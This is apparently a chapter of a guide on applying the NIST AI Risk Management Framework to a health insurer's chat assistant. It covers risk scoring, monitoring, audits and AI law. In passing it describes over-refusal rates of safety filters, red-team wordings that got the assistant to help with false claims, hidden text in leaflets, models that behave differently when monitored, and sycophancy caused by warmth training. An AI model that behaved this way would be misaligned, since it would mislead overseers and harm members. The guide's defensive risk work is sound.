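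CORTEX is a formula for scoring 29 types of AI failure. Likelihood, from 0 to 5, depends on how often the failure appears in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases. Impact, from 1 to 5, depends on the kind of harm, who is exposed to it and which laws apply. The formula turns the product of likelihood (L) and impact (I) into a number between 0 and 1:

U = 1 − e^(−3 × L × I / 25)

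It then combines U with five values for the system's setting, such as how sensitive its users' situation is and how much risk its safeguards leave. U has a weight of 35%, and the other five share the rest. For the public chat assistant that Muhammad and colleagues use as their example, those five always contribute 0.4375, so:

Score = 0.35 × U + 0.4375

With those settings, the insurer's harm A (L × I = 8) scores 0.653 and harm B (L × I = 5) scores 0.595, so A still ranks first. The formula ranks harms exactly as the matrix does whenever the five settings are the same for every harm.

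CORTEX also has a simulation that varies likelihood and impact by up to 10% in either direction. The product then ranges from about 6.5 to 9.7 for A and from about 4.1 to 6.1 for B. These ranges don't overlap, so the simulation would never rank B first. But the insurer's uncertainty about B's likelihood is fiftyfold, and the simulation can't reflect that unless someone enters it.

Other features are just as doubtful:

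- A failure with a likelihood of zero still scores 0.438, while the highest score in the example is 0.770. The two failures with zero likelihood had two and three recorded incidents, so even the zero doesn't mean "never".
- An organisation that applies all four functions of the AI RMF gets a governance value of 0.85 to 0.95, compared with 0.75 for the chat assistant. The formula adds this value to the risk, so better governance raises the score.
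- Incident counts reflect what people notice and report. They don't show how often each system was used, and a harm like the missed nurse's call may never enter the database.

These problems are easy to find because Muhammad and colleagues published their weights and inputs. Their 29 failure types could also help an organisation look for gaps in its own list. But the insurer should not use the scores to decide which harm to fix first.

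#### Estimating risk while a system runs

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, start from a better definition. They define risk as the expected size of the harm, which means multiplying the harm in each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results:

R = Σ L(ω) × p(ω)

Here ω is an outcome, L(ω) is the harm it does and p(ω) is its probability. The expected losses for harms A and B are simple cases of this.

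CENTRY is a design for software that monitors an AI system in use. It predicts the system's next interactions, measures how far the real ones differ from its predictions, and updates its estimate of how much risk comes from the data, the hardware and the model. It can then change how the system uses those three components. Suppose the insurer's assistant starts referring half as many members to nurses as it did last month. CENTRY might flag the change and trace it to a model update.

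The insurer could not learn from CENTRY how many members the change had hurt. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that CENTRY does not directly observe the harm, its probability or the total risk, and that somebody has to supply a suitable measure of harm for each field. Their proof that the method meets certain safety limits holds only under stated assumptions. They also set the limit on the total risk, so unusually low risk from hardware could offset excessive risk from the model, which an insurer that wants a firm limit on dangerous advice should not allow.

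#### Modelling misuse step by step

A risk model can divide the harm from misuse into factors that people can estimate separately. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for nine kinds of cyberattack, estimating how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Human experts, and language models used in place of experts, convert benchmark scores into those estimates, and a simulation combines them. The conversion is the weakest step, because nobody has much data on how benchmark scores relate to real attacks.

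The insurer can do a small version for false claims. Suppose 50 members a year each try one false claim worth $2,000. In the insurer's uplift study, volunteers succeeded 48% of the time without the assistant and 60% with it. The expected losses are:

- Without the assistant: 50 × 0.48 × $2,000 = $48,000
- With the assistant: 50 × 0.60 × $2,000 = $60,000

The assistant would therefore add $12,000 a year. The study's 95% interval for the gain is −7 to +31 percentage points, which corresponds to anything from saving $7,000 to adding $31,000 a year.

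But if faster drafting raises the number of attempts from 50 to 150, the loss with the assistant is $180,000 and the increase is $132,000. The insurer ran a study of 100 people to measure the success rate, but the number of attempts matters more and nobody has measured it. The best reason to build the model is to find this out, even if the final figure is unreliable. The head of claims should count suspicious claims each month before considering a larger uplift study.

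### When to use numbers

Critics of quantifying risk usually argue that honest qualitative judgement is better than false precision. A guess looks like a measurement when it is written as a dollar amount, and an executive who sees "$250,000" may never learn that half of the calculation came from a conversation with the claims team. People also tend to leave out whatever they can't count. These criticisms are valid for a score like 0.653 that comes from two rankings and a set of chosen weights. The critics are also right that no method of converting unfair treatment into money will satisfy everyone.

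But verbal ratings have the same weaknesses, and these are harder to notice. The insurer rates dangerous emergency advice as "rare" in its register. The chief medical officer may take this to mean 1 in 1,000 conversations, while a board member thinks of once in ten years. "Rare" is also hard to disprove, whereas three cases in a year would disprove "no more than two a year". The federal agencies mostly avoided false precision by giving no likelihood at all, and they could not properly match their safeguards to their risks.

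The insurer doesn't always need a level of risk. The nursing ranking has already failed the fairness limit, and converting that result into dollars would only let someone argue that the harm is small. A level of risk is useful when the insurer has to choose which problem to fix first or how much to spend on a safeguard. The insurer should then express the risk as a range, say which parts are guesses, and check whether the decision changes within the range.

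The range at the start of this section was 0.02 to 0.24 serious injuries a year. The insurer could prevent nearly all of them by passing every message about symptoms to a nurse. If it is willing to spend $1 million to prevent one serious injury, this safeguard is worth between about $20,000 and $240,000 a year. If the safeguard costs $15,000 a year, the insurer should buy it without further study. If it costs $60,000, the answer depends on the guesses behind the range. The easiest guess to improve is the share of members who follow the assistant's advice, because the insurer can ask its field-test volunteers what they would do next. If it has to decide before those results arrive, it should pay for the nurses, because buying the safeguard by mistake would waste at most $40,000 a year, while rejecting it by mistake could leave a member with a lasting injury.

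## Acting on the results and watching the system after release

The insurer now has test results for most of its harm register and has to decide what to release. The AI RMF covers this decision under Manage, and an organisation can work through the main subcategories in this order:

1. **Decide whether to proceed** (Manage 1.1). Does the system do its job, and should it go ahead?
2. **Rank the risks** (Manage 1.2) by impact, likelihood and the resources or methods available.
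3. **Choose a response** to each serious risk (Manage 1.3). The organisation can mitigate the risk (reduce it), transfer it (have someone else bear the cost), avoid it (give up whatever causes it) or accept it.
4. **Record the residual risk** to the organisations that buy the system and the people who use it (Manage 1.4).
5. **Assign someone to switch the system off** if it misbehaves (Manage 2.4).

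In practice, the first decision is provisional, because it often depends on whether the third step turns up a good enough response.

### Three harms from the register

NIST's *Manage*, the Playbook chapter for this function, recommends prioritizing risks involving physical safety, legal liability, regulatory compliance, and harm to individuals, groups or society. These categories cover nearly every row of the register, so the insurer has to rank the rows itself. It ranks emergencies first because one mistake there could kill someone.

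| | Emergency advice | Nursing ranking | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 told to wait | At least 90% of other members' chance of a call | Usable help in at most 2% of attempts |
| Result | No failures in 3,000 tests | 67% | 0.8% for ordinary wording, 62% for the red team's best |
| Response | Mitigate | Avoid | Mitigate, then accept the rest |
| Released? | Yes, with nurses | No | Yes, with extra checks |

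**Emergency advice.** The assistant met its limit, but the insurer still pays for nurses to take over any conversation about symptoms. Suppose the software that spots these conversations catches 98% of them. Of the 2,000 members a year with emergency symptoms, 40 would get their answer from the assistant. If it told 0.1% of those 40 to wait, that would be one person every 25 years. But the rate may be higher in this group, because both the software and the assistant could easily miss an emergency described in a vague message. In the worst case, all of the assistant's failures, up to two a year, are among those 40, and the nurses prevent none of them. The insurer should record two a year as the residual risk until it has tested the assistant on messages that the software misses.

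The developer could rebuild the nursing ranking to predict need, but that would take months and require a new test, so the chief medical officer drops the feature. The nurses go back to discharge lists and referrals. This avoids the risk of the ranking, but the old lists also miss ill members who rarely see a doctor. The officer therefore has the nurses phone members with a serious diagnosis who have had no appointment for a year.

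To deal with false claims, the insurer blocks the wording that the red team found, phones clinics about large claims, and accepts the remaining risk. It also considers transferring the risk, and NIST suggests checking insurance policies, warranties and contracts for ways to do this. A fraud policy would reimburse this insurer, but not another company that paid a false claim the assistant helped to write.

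NIST defines residual risk in Manage 1.4 as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". Harms as different as a heart attack and a false claim can't sensibly be added together, so the insurer keeps a separate figure for each. Manage 1.4 calls only for documenting residual risks, but the optional Playbook suggests also disclosing them to buyers and others downstream. The insurer could tell members, in a line above the chat box, that the assistant can miss an emergency and that anyone with chest pain should call an ambulance.

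NIST lists several reasons to switch a system off, including a risk that exceeds the organisation's tolerance and a problem the organisation lacks the capacity to fix. It also recommends having a backup, preserving the evidence, finding the cause, and setting conditions for turning the system back on. The insurer's backup is its telephone helpline, which could not handle 200,000 conversations a month. Staff will therefore hesitate to shut down the whole system, so the insurer needs a way to turn off one function at a time.

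### Why behavioural faults are hard to repair

A programmer can usually find the faulty lines in ordinary software, change them and confirm that the flaw is gone. But no single line of code in a language model produces the advice that a member should wait until Monday. The developer can retrain the model or adjust it internally, and the insurer can edit the assistant's instructions or add a filter. Any of these changes may fix the fault and cause another.

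#### Retraining can shift other behaviour

Suppose members find the assistant cold, and the developer trains it to be kinder. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025) describes the risk of doing so. A warmer assistant might be more likely to agree with a member who says her chest pain is probably nothing.

Updates can also have stranger side effects. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which training a model on insecure code made it misbehave on prompts unrelated to code, and training on outdated bird names made it behave as if it were in the 19th century. These experiments show that such side effects are possible, but not how often normal updates cause them.

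Developers can also patch a model without retraining it, by altering its internal signals while it runs. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested four such methods on requests that models should have refused. For each request, they wrote 19 harmful variants and 10 harmless requests with similar structure or wording. In some cases, the patched model refused many more of the harmless requests but scored about the same on a general knowledge test, so developers who ran only that test would have missed the damage.

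*Mind the Gaps* (2026) reports more encouraging results, but only for problems unrelated to the repair. After repairs to single faults in code-writing models, a measure of output quality on these problems fell by 0.14% and 2.03% for the large models and by 4.11% for a small one. *PatchBench* found the damage close to the repair, so after blocking a request for help with a false claim, the insurer should test honest questions that use the same words.

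#### Filters block legitimate requests

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), an unprotected model refused 8 of 100 harmless prompts, and 26 went unanswered when a second model guarded it. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) measured the trade-off between refusing harmless prompts and answering unsafe ones for one filter. When the filter was set to refuse 4% of harmless test prompts, 4.6% of the unsafe ones got an answer, and this fell to 2.4% when it was set to refuse 10%.

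Suppose the insurer's filter behaved the same way, and members had 20,000 honest conversations about claims each month. The stricter setting would refuse 1,200 more of them a month, or 14,400 a year. If 50 members a year try a false claim, it would deny help to about one more of them (50 × 2.2%). Real questions about claims would probably trigger the filter less often than the test prompts did. But even at a tenth of the rate, the filter would refuse 1,440 more honest conversations a year to stop about one false claim, so the insurer would do better to spend its money on phoning clinics.

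#### Every fix needs a new statistical test

*Trace2Skill* (2026) tracked an AI agent's performance as a program repeatedly edited the agent's written instructions. After one edit, the agent passed 57 tasks it had previously failed but failed 21 it had passed. After another, it newly passed 26 and newly failed 46.

The insurer can judge such a result by comparing the difference with √(gained + lost). If the tasks are independent, a difference of more than about twice that figure is unlikely to be chance. For the first edit, the difference is 36 and twice the square root is about 18, so the edit helped. For the second, the difference is −20 and twice the square root is about 17, so the edit probably did harm. The insurer should also read every newly failed conversation, because clearer answers about referrals do not make up for telling one heart patient to wait.

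The test also needs fresh questions. In the *Jev* study, the filter refused more harmless prompts on new data than the tuning limit allowed. A team can also compare the old and new versions' answers to the same questions to look for changes that nobody predicted. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) gives examples of what this can find, including more factual errors, answers that contradict themselves, and blanks left for the user to fill in.

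### What to watch after release

Even a well-tested assistant will meet situations that its testers did not think of. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), set out what makes monitoring difficult. NIST held three workshops in 2025, with 33, 26 and 157 attendees, and its staff reviewed 87 papers. They sorted the monitoring into six categories:

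| Category | Main obstacles | What the insurer could watch |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Setting baselines, detecting gradual decline, and finding reliable correct answers to compare with | Accuracy in Spanish |
| Operations | Logs scattered across systems, and hidden costs such as human labour | Whether handovers to nurses work at night |
| Human factors | Little insight into who the users are, what they want and how the system changes their behaviour; few people answer surveys | Whether members follow the advice |
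| Security | Models that may behave differently when monitored | Hidden text in leaflets |
| Compliance | Little tracking of users who break the terms of service, and complex, changing rules | Requests for help with false claims |
| Large-scale impacts | No settled measures of benefit to people, incident logs that miss widespread harm, and open-weight models that nobody can track or recall | Which clinics gain and lose patients |

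Across all six categories, organisations lack trusted standards and qualified staff, monitoring is expensive, and reading people's conversations can invade their privacy. Human factors came up more often, relative to other topics, among attendees than in the papers. Rao and colleagues take this as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject.

This catalogue lists obstacles that practitioners and researchers reported, so it cannot show how common each one is. It also leaves basic questions unanswered, such as how often to monitor and who should do it.

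The insurer pays its members' hospital bills, so it can check for harm in a way that most deployers can't. Each month, a nurse could check whether each member who had an emergency admission had written to the assistant in the two days before it. This would find dangerous answers that members never complained about and that the software never classified as being about symptoms. The bills may arrive weeks after the admission. The insurer should tell members that it makes this check.

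### Why harm to outsiders is hardest to see

Monitoring usually starts with the system's records, which contain conversations with users. They don't show a rival insurer that pays a false claim or a clinic that the assistant never mentions. Feedback forms have the same gap. People will not report a problem if they don't know that they can, according to one paper that Rao and colleagues cite.

Harm to many people is also hard to see when each person's share is small. Suppose the assistant never recommends 300 small clinics that each normally get 100 visits a month from the insurer's members, and each clinic loses two of those visits as a result. Chance alone typically moves a clinic's monthly total by about 10 (√100), so no clinic can notice the loss. Together they lose 600 of 30,000 visits, and chance would typically move that total by only about 173 (√30,000). The insurer can easily see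 the loss because it has all the bills.

An incident log would not record this harm, because it didn't happen on a particular day to a particular victim. Rao and colleagues quote researchers who ask how incident reports could capture harm that is spread across thousands of people and may be unobservable in any one of them. Even the combined figures would not establish the cause, because a new hospital nearby could also take 600 visits. The insurer would have to compare these clinics with similar ones that the assistant does recommend.

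Some effects take years to appear or come from many companies' systems combined. If every insurer's assistant makes false claims slightly easier to write, premiums may rise everywhere, and no single company's records will show why. Companies also have little reason to look. Workshop attendees told NIST that developers and deployers lack requirements or incentives to worry about harm to people. A regulator or industry body that can combine data from many companies could find these effects more easily.

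### NIST's theorem about guardrails

On 9 June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that supports continuous monitoring and updating. According to the announcement, NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt (a message written to get around the guardrails).

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, treats guardrails as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. He first assumes that prompts can be of any length. The set of forbidden prompts is then infinite, because an attacker can always add another harmless sentence to a forbidden prompt. The rest of the proof adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem:

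1. Pick a large number n, and consider the statement "every program that prints prompt x is longer than n bits".
2. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, so the statement is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of them. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found that prompt, and print it.
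4. The search program has a fixed part plus the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write. For a large enough n, the program is shorter than n bits, which contradicts the statement it has just verified.

So the checker can never verify some true statements about forbidden prompts. Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which limit prompt length but still allow far too many prompts to test.

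However, the unprovable statement is about the length of computer programs, not whether a prompt is harmful. The proof alone does not support Vassilev's conclusion that some prompts will get past any policy. A filter that blocks every prompt is finite, and no prompt gets past it. Such a filter would be useless, so the conclusion matters only for guardrails that also let legitimate requests through, and the proof does not use that condition.

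Pérez-Acle's *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) does include that condition for a gatekeeper that decides which computer programs may run. He proves that no rulebook with checkable evidence can approve every safe program and no unsafe one. He states that his theorems neither show that deployed agents fail nor give a probability of harm. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, he found that the obstacle comes more from adversarial programs than from typical ones.

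According to Pérez-Acle, a gatekeeper can still be useful if it has a checkable list that contains everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. The insurer can make such a list of approved phone numbers. If software removes every number that is not on the list, including numbers spelled out in words, hidden text in a leaflet cannot make the assistant give out a false one.

Neither theorem gives a failure rate for the insurer's assistant, and neither deals with biased rankings or bad advice in ordinary use. The better argument for continuous updating is that people keep finding new ways around guardrails. Vassilev cites 2025 experiments in which attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time.

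His advice is sound even if the theorem proves less than NIST's announcement suggests. He recommends constant red teaming, regular updates to the guardrails, and preparation to limit the damage and recover quickly, so that attacks take more resources than attackers have. If fraudsters need a week to find a wording that works, they can use it for up to a year at an insurer that tests annually, while monthly testing has a good chance of cutting that to a few weeks.

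### When the developer changes the model

The insurer's test results apply to one version of a model that another company controls. NIST suggests that deployers monitor models they get from others, apply their own risk tolerance to them, and stop using any that exceed it. It lists warning signs in a supplier, such as irregular releases and sparse documentation. Developers should tell customers about known limitations and the requirements for safe operation. This guidance is not binding, and NIST sets no notice period for a model change.

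Rao and colleagues report that developers don't know how people use their models unless deployers tell them, and that deployers struggle to keep up with developers' new releases. Sharing conversation logs would help both, but the logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally pass on without consent.

The insurer therefore has to put these duties in its contract. Retesting emergencies alone means reading 3,000 conversations at two minutes each, which is 100 hours, or about a week for three nurses. With the Spanish and misuse tests as well, 30 days' notice of a change is reasonable. The contract should also require:

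- a description of what changed and why
- access to the new version for testing before members get it
- continued access to the old version until the new one passes
- a named contact at each company, and a deadline for reporting serious faults to the other

A developer may refuse to keep an old version running if it has a security flaw. The insurer can then turn off the affected functions until it finishes testing.

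### Reporting and sharing incidents

Under Manage 4.3, organisations tell the relevant people, including affected communities, about incidents and errors. NIST suggests keeping one database of errors, near misses and harms, with the date, severity and response for each, and another of every change to the system. It also suggests sharing information about errors and near misses with public incident databases and with organisations that run similar systems.

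Suppose the monthly check finds a man who had a heart attack the day after the assistant told him to rest. The insurer could respond as follows:

1. The chief medical officer or deputy turns off the function that gave the answer.
2. Staff save the conversation, the model version and the assistant's instructions at the time.
3. Nurses search for similar conversations and phone those members the same day.
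4. The insurer tells the man or his family what happened, and its lawyers check whether it must notify a regulator.
5. It sends the developer an example that reproduces the fault, without personal details.
6. It publishes a short account, so that other insurers can test for the same fault.

The last step is the most likely to be left out. Attendees at NIST's workshops said companies lack incentives to report incidents, and were themselves unsure where to report bad model behaviour as opposed to a security flaw. Rao and colleagues also found no agreed definition of an AI incident and no central body to report to. Each public database uses its own criteria, and workshop attendees said incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. A low number of published incidents is therefore weak evidence that assistants like the insurer's are safe.

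### Can an organisation follow the framework and still not know?

In *AI Deployment Authorisation*, Saparning (2026) argues that an organisation can comply fully with the AI RMF and still not know whether its system is safe enough to deploy in a hospital or a power grid. The framework sets no thresholds or decision rules. He contrasts this with aviation, where regulators issue airworthiness certificates rather than asking airlines to map their risks.

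He proposes a certificate for each use of an AI system, based on scores from 0 to 100 for risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. The system would need to reach a threshold on every score. Where safety is at stake, the lower end of each score's margin of error would have to reach it too. A regulator could revoke the certificate after a serious incident.

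NIST wrote the framework to inform the decision on whether to proceed with an AI system, but left that decision to others. Each organisation sets its own risk tolerance, and the framework calls for it to decide whether to proceed and to have evidence that the system is safe and within that tolerance. An organisation that did all this would know whether the system was acceptable, but only by its own standard.

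The insurer can show that its assistant probably tells fewer than 1 in 1,000 members with emergency symptoms to wait, but it cannot use the framework to confirm that 1 in 1,000 was the right limit. Saparning is correct about that gap, which matters most when the people at risk had no part in setting the limit.

Saparning's certificate would move the decision to a regulator, which is an improvement where outsiders bear the harm. But the regulator would still have to choose the thresholds, and someone would still have to turn guesses about likelihood and severity into a score. The formula also needs correcting, because Saparning defines the risk score as the expected probability and severity of harm but approves systems that score high enough, which makes a more dangerous system more likely to pass. He presumably meant to approve systems with low enough scores.

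## Judging whether the work was done and whether it helped

An auditor, a regulator or a company thinking of buying the insurer's assistant usually sees the insurer's file, not the testing. The file can be long and tidy yet contain no test results, so the reader has to work out which records came from testing the assistant.

### Reading the file

The insurer could honestly hold every record in this table:

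| Function | Paperwork only | A test and its result |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | A policy that makes the chief medical officer responsible for the assistant | The officer's signed refusal to release the nursing ranking, and the log of a Saturday-night drill in which the deputy switched off the symptom function in 11 minutes |
| Map | The Generative AI Profile's twelve risks, each marked "considered" | A harm register dated before testing began, with notes from the night worker who explained that a 10 a.m. call is useless to her |
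| Measure | "Bias testing: complete" | Counts for both groups (180 of 300 high-need members on the call list in one, 48 of 120 in the other), a ratio of 67% against a minimum of 90%, and the word "fail" |
| Manage | A plan to monitor the assistant every month | March's emergency admissions, the conversations a nurse read, the dangerous answer she found, and the time at which staff turned the function off |

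The paperwork is useful because the policy identifies who is responsible. But someone could have written everything in the middle column without opening the assistant. Each entry in the right column contains a number or a decision that could have been different.

The reader should then check some of the results, starting with dates and versions. The limits should predate the tests, and the test report should cover the model version members use today.

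Checking the nurses' marking is harder, because a small random sample is almost useless for testing a claim as strong as the insurer's. The insurer reports no unsafe answers in 3,000 emergency conversations, and its limit allows fewer than three. If an auditor rereads 60 of the conversations at random and agrees with the nurses every time, then by the 3/n rule the nurses could still have marked up to 5% of the 3,000, or 150, wrongly.

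Planting errors works better. The auditor writes 50 conversations with plainly unsafe answers and mixes them into the pile before the nurses mark it. If the nurses catch only 40, they miss about one unsafe answer in five. In that case, 3,000 clean conversations are not enough to show that the insurer meets its limit, and it would need about 3,750.

An auditor can also check whether the team understands its own system. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, suggest testing whether developers can predict what a system will do in new situations. The auditor could give the insurer's team 50 unfamiliar messages and ask which ones the assistant will pass to a nurse. If the team does no better than guessing, it should not expect its old results to hold for new kinds of message.

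### Signs of empty compliance

A file with no failed tests needs an explanation. Suppose the insurer runs 15 independent tests on a new system, and each has an 80% chance of passing. All 15 will pass only about 3.5% of the time (0.8¹⁵). The system may be unusually good, but it's also possible that the tests were easy or that somebody set the pass limits after the tests were run. Some teams also fix failures before the formal test, and the auditor can then ask for the earlier results.

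A register that lists no harm as unmeasured is just as suspicious, because its writers have either left out harms that nobody can measure yet, such as members' dependence on the assistant for comfort, or made up figures for them.

If the chief medical officer has never delayed a release, an outsider cannot tell whether the officer really has the power to do so. The auditor should ask when the officer came closest to delaying one, and talk to the project manager separately.

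The insurer's file does well on all of this. It lists dependence on the assistant as unmeasured and records failures for the ranking and the red-team test. A company that knows what auditors look for could add a token failure and a week's delay, so it helps to ask what the company gave up because of each failure. The insurer dropped the ranking, a feature it had already paid for, because of one of these failures.

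Smaller clues include signatures all dated the same day and row after row of results just inside the limit. A check that every heading has text under it would miss them. GAO reviewed 17 federal assessments, and most would have passed such a check even though none evaluated a level of risk.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

A buyer who asks for test results may get a certificate instead. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests that an organisation runs a management system that meets the standard. According to Dhiman, the standard's annex contains 38 controls under nine objectives. The organisation's Statement of Applicability lists the controls it applies and its reasons for leaving out any others. The certifier then checks that the policies, risk assessments and reviews exist and that staff follow them.

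The certifier does not test how a model behaves. The insurer would rightly have kept its certificate in the month its ranking failed, because its process found the fault and the chief medical officer acted on it. But it could also have kept the certificate if it had set the minimum at 60% instead of 90%, then passed and released the same ranking.

A certificate may also cover less than the buyer assumes. It may apply to one department, or belong to the developer and not to the insurer. A buyer should ask for four things:

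- the scope of the certificate
- the Statement of Applicability
- the findings of the latest yearly check
- test results for the version on offer

The certificate still has some value, particularly to a small buyer that cannot audit every supplier, because an organisation with no process would struggle to get one. It does not prove compliance with the law, and Dhiman calls treating it as proof "a category error with liability consequences".

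### Who does the reviewing

Reviewers with the best access to a system are usually the least independent of its owner.

| | The insurer's own audit staff | A firm the insurer hires | A regulator or outside researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Nearly everything, including colleagues who talk freely | Whatever the contract allows | A regulator sees what the law lets it demand; a researcher often sees only the public product |
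| Independence | Low: the same employer pays them | Medium: the insurer can hire someone else next year | High, though outsiders may have aims of their own |
| Likely failure | Softening bad news | Accepting a narrow scope | Missing faults that appear only in internal data |

The insurer needs more than one kind of evaluator. An outside researcher with a member's login could find dangerous advice about chest pain, but could not discover that the ranking misses ill people who rarely see a doctor. Finding that requires medical data on thousands of members. The insurer's own staff could find it in weeks, but they would have to report it to the executives who wanted the ranking.

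Hired firms fall in between. New York's bias audits show how hiring them can go wrong, since researchers could not find one auditor that had failed a tool on any point. A better contract would help. The board, rather than the project manager, should appoint the firm for a fixed term and pay it the same fee whatever it finds. The firm should choose its own test cases, read raw conversations and publish its summary without the insurer's edits.

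Governments can reserve outside review for high-stakes systems. In Canada, as Irigoyen and colleagues describe, a federal team that automates decisions about people must first complete a questionnaire with 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation. The answers place the system at one of four levels. Systems at the top level, which includes immigration and parole decisions, need external peer review and yearly recertification. This is a sensible way to ration scarce reviewers. But the team answers the questions itself, so if it underrates its own risks, its system may never get an external review.

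### Where following a framework has legal effect

The AI RMF is voluntary, but a legislature can reward organisations for following it. Two US states have tried this, and one has since reversed its decision.

#### Texas

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (Texas Legislature, 2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, does not hold a company liable for a violation that it discovers through feedback, through testing such as red teaming, by following a state agency's guidelines, or through an internal review. Only the internal review route requires the company to substantially comply with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework.

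This protection is less useful than it appears, because nearly all of the act's prohibitions on private companies require intent. For example, a company may not deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, but a worse result for one group alone does not prove that intent. The insurer's ranking passed over ill members by accident, so it probably would not have violated the act. Insurers are also exempt from the discrimination clause when they provide insurance services, as long as insurance law on unfair discrimination covers them.

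The testing route is better. A company that finds a violation by red teaming gets the same protection even if it hasn't followed the profile, so the act gives companies at least as much reason to look for problems as to complete paperwork.

Only the attorney general can bring a case under the act, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. Penalties run from $10,000 for a violation the company could have fixed to $200,000 for one it could not, with more for each day a violation continues. After a complaint, the attorney general can ask for the system's purpose, the type of training data, its inputs and outputs, the metrics the company uses, known limitations, and monitoring after release. Auditors elsewhere could use the same list. A company would need more than policies to answer the request for metrics, which the insurer can answer from its register.

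#### Colorado

Colorado's 2024 act gave frameworks more weight. It required deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that deployers could demonstrate this care with a risk management programme consistent with the AI RMF. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), organisations that had broken the act had a defence if they both complied with a recognised framework and took steps to discover and correct violations. IRMI, an insurance publisher, reproduces the wording, which names the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001.

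On 14 May 2026, the governor signed a replacement. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* lists what the legislature removed: the duty of reasonable care, the annual impact assessments, the required risk management programme and the defences. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) does not mention the AI RMF at all. It applies to automated tools that materially influence important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or health care. Deployers must:

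- tell people that they use such a tool
- explain an adverse decision within 30 days
- let people correct wrong data
- offer a human review where that is commercially reasonable
- keep records for three years

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

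Losing the defence matters little because the duty it protected companies from is gone too. Companies also no longer have to look for discrimination in advance, which is a bigger loss because the new rights help only people who have already received a bad decision, and individual complaints rarely reveal bias against a group. Colorado's general discrimination law still applies.

Most of this would not apply to the insurer. The law treats insurers subject to Colorado's separate rules on insurance algorithms as compliant in their insurance work. It also exempts organisations covered by the federal health privacy act from most of its duties, except in employment decisions.

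The law does define a "meaningful" human reviewer in terms that auditors anywhere could use. The reviewer has the authority to override the decision, has training, considers the primary evidence, does not default to the system's output, and can find out the main factors behind that output. The insurer's nurses would have failed on the last point because they were to see only names and phone numbers.

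#### The European Union

EU law requires risk management for high-risk systems, and following the AI RMF earns no formal credit. Irigoyen and colleagues divide the duty into identifying risks; estimating those from foreseeable misuse; reducing risks through design, controls, information and training; and testing the system. An organisation that has used the AI RMF will already have much of the material it needs, but it must still show that each system meets each legal requirement.

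If a company follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has adopted for this purpose, authorities will presume that it complies with the parts of the law the standard covers. Dhiman reports that these standards were still being prepared in mid-2026, and that the delay was one of the stated reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In the meantime, following ISO/IEC 42001 does not give companies the same presumption of compliance.

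Other parts of the Act already apply. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Those powers apply to the insurer's developer, not the insurer. A ban on AI systems that make sexual images of children, or of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. Fines for banned practices can reach 7% of turnover.

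Dhiman also warns that a system's legal risk category can differ from its measured risk. A system on the Act's high-risk list may do little harm, and the insurer's nursing ranking, which is probably not on the list, failed its test badly. An organisation should record both findings and never use one to dismiss the other. Dhiman also cites critics who say that companies mostly assess their own conformity and that enforcement varies between member states.

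### The gaps that reviewers name

Security auditors can work from NIST's catalogue of more than 1,000 security controls, grouped into 20 families. One control requires an organisation to give users only the access their tasks need, which an auditor can check by inspecting user accounts. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, point out that the AI RMF has no equivalent catalogue. Without one, it is hard to find possible safeguards, judge whether a set of them is complete, or compare developers.

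They also find that the framework is not built around particular threats, so a developer could work through all of it without asking how an attacker would get past each safeguard. The framework is also so general that it is hard to notice what is missing for a specific use. They were writing about the most advanced models, before the Generative AI Profile added its suggested actions, but the insurer still cannot look up a control for a ranking that overlooks people who rarely see a doctor.

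#### The burden of proof

Wasil and colleagues object that nobody has to show that a system is safe before releasing it. They want regulators to set risk limits and developers of high-risk systems to prove that their systems fall below those limits, as in nuclear power, where reactor designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. However, they strongly agree with NIST's advice to stop when risks are unacceptable.

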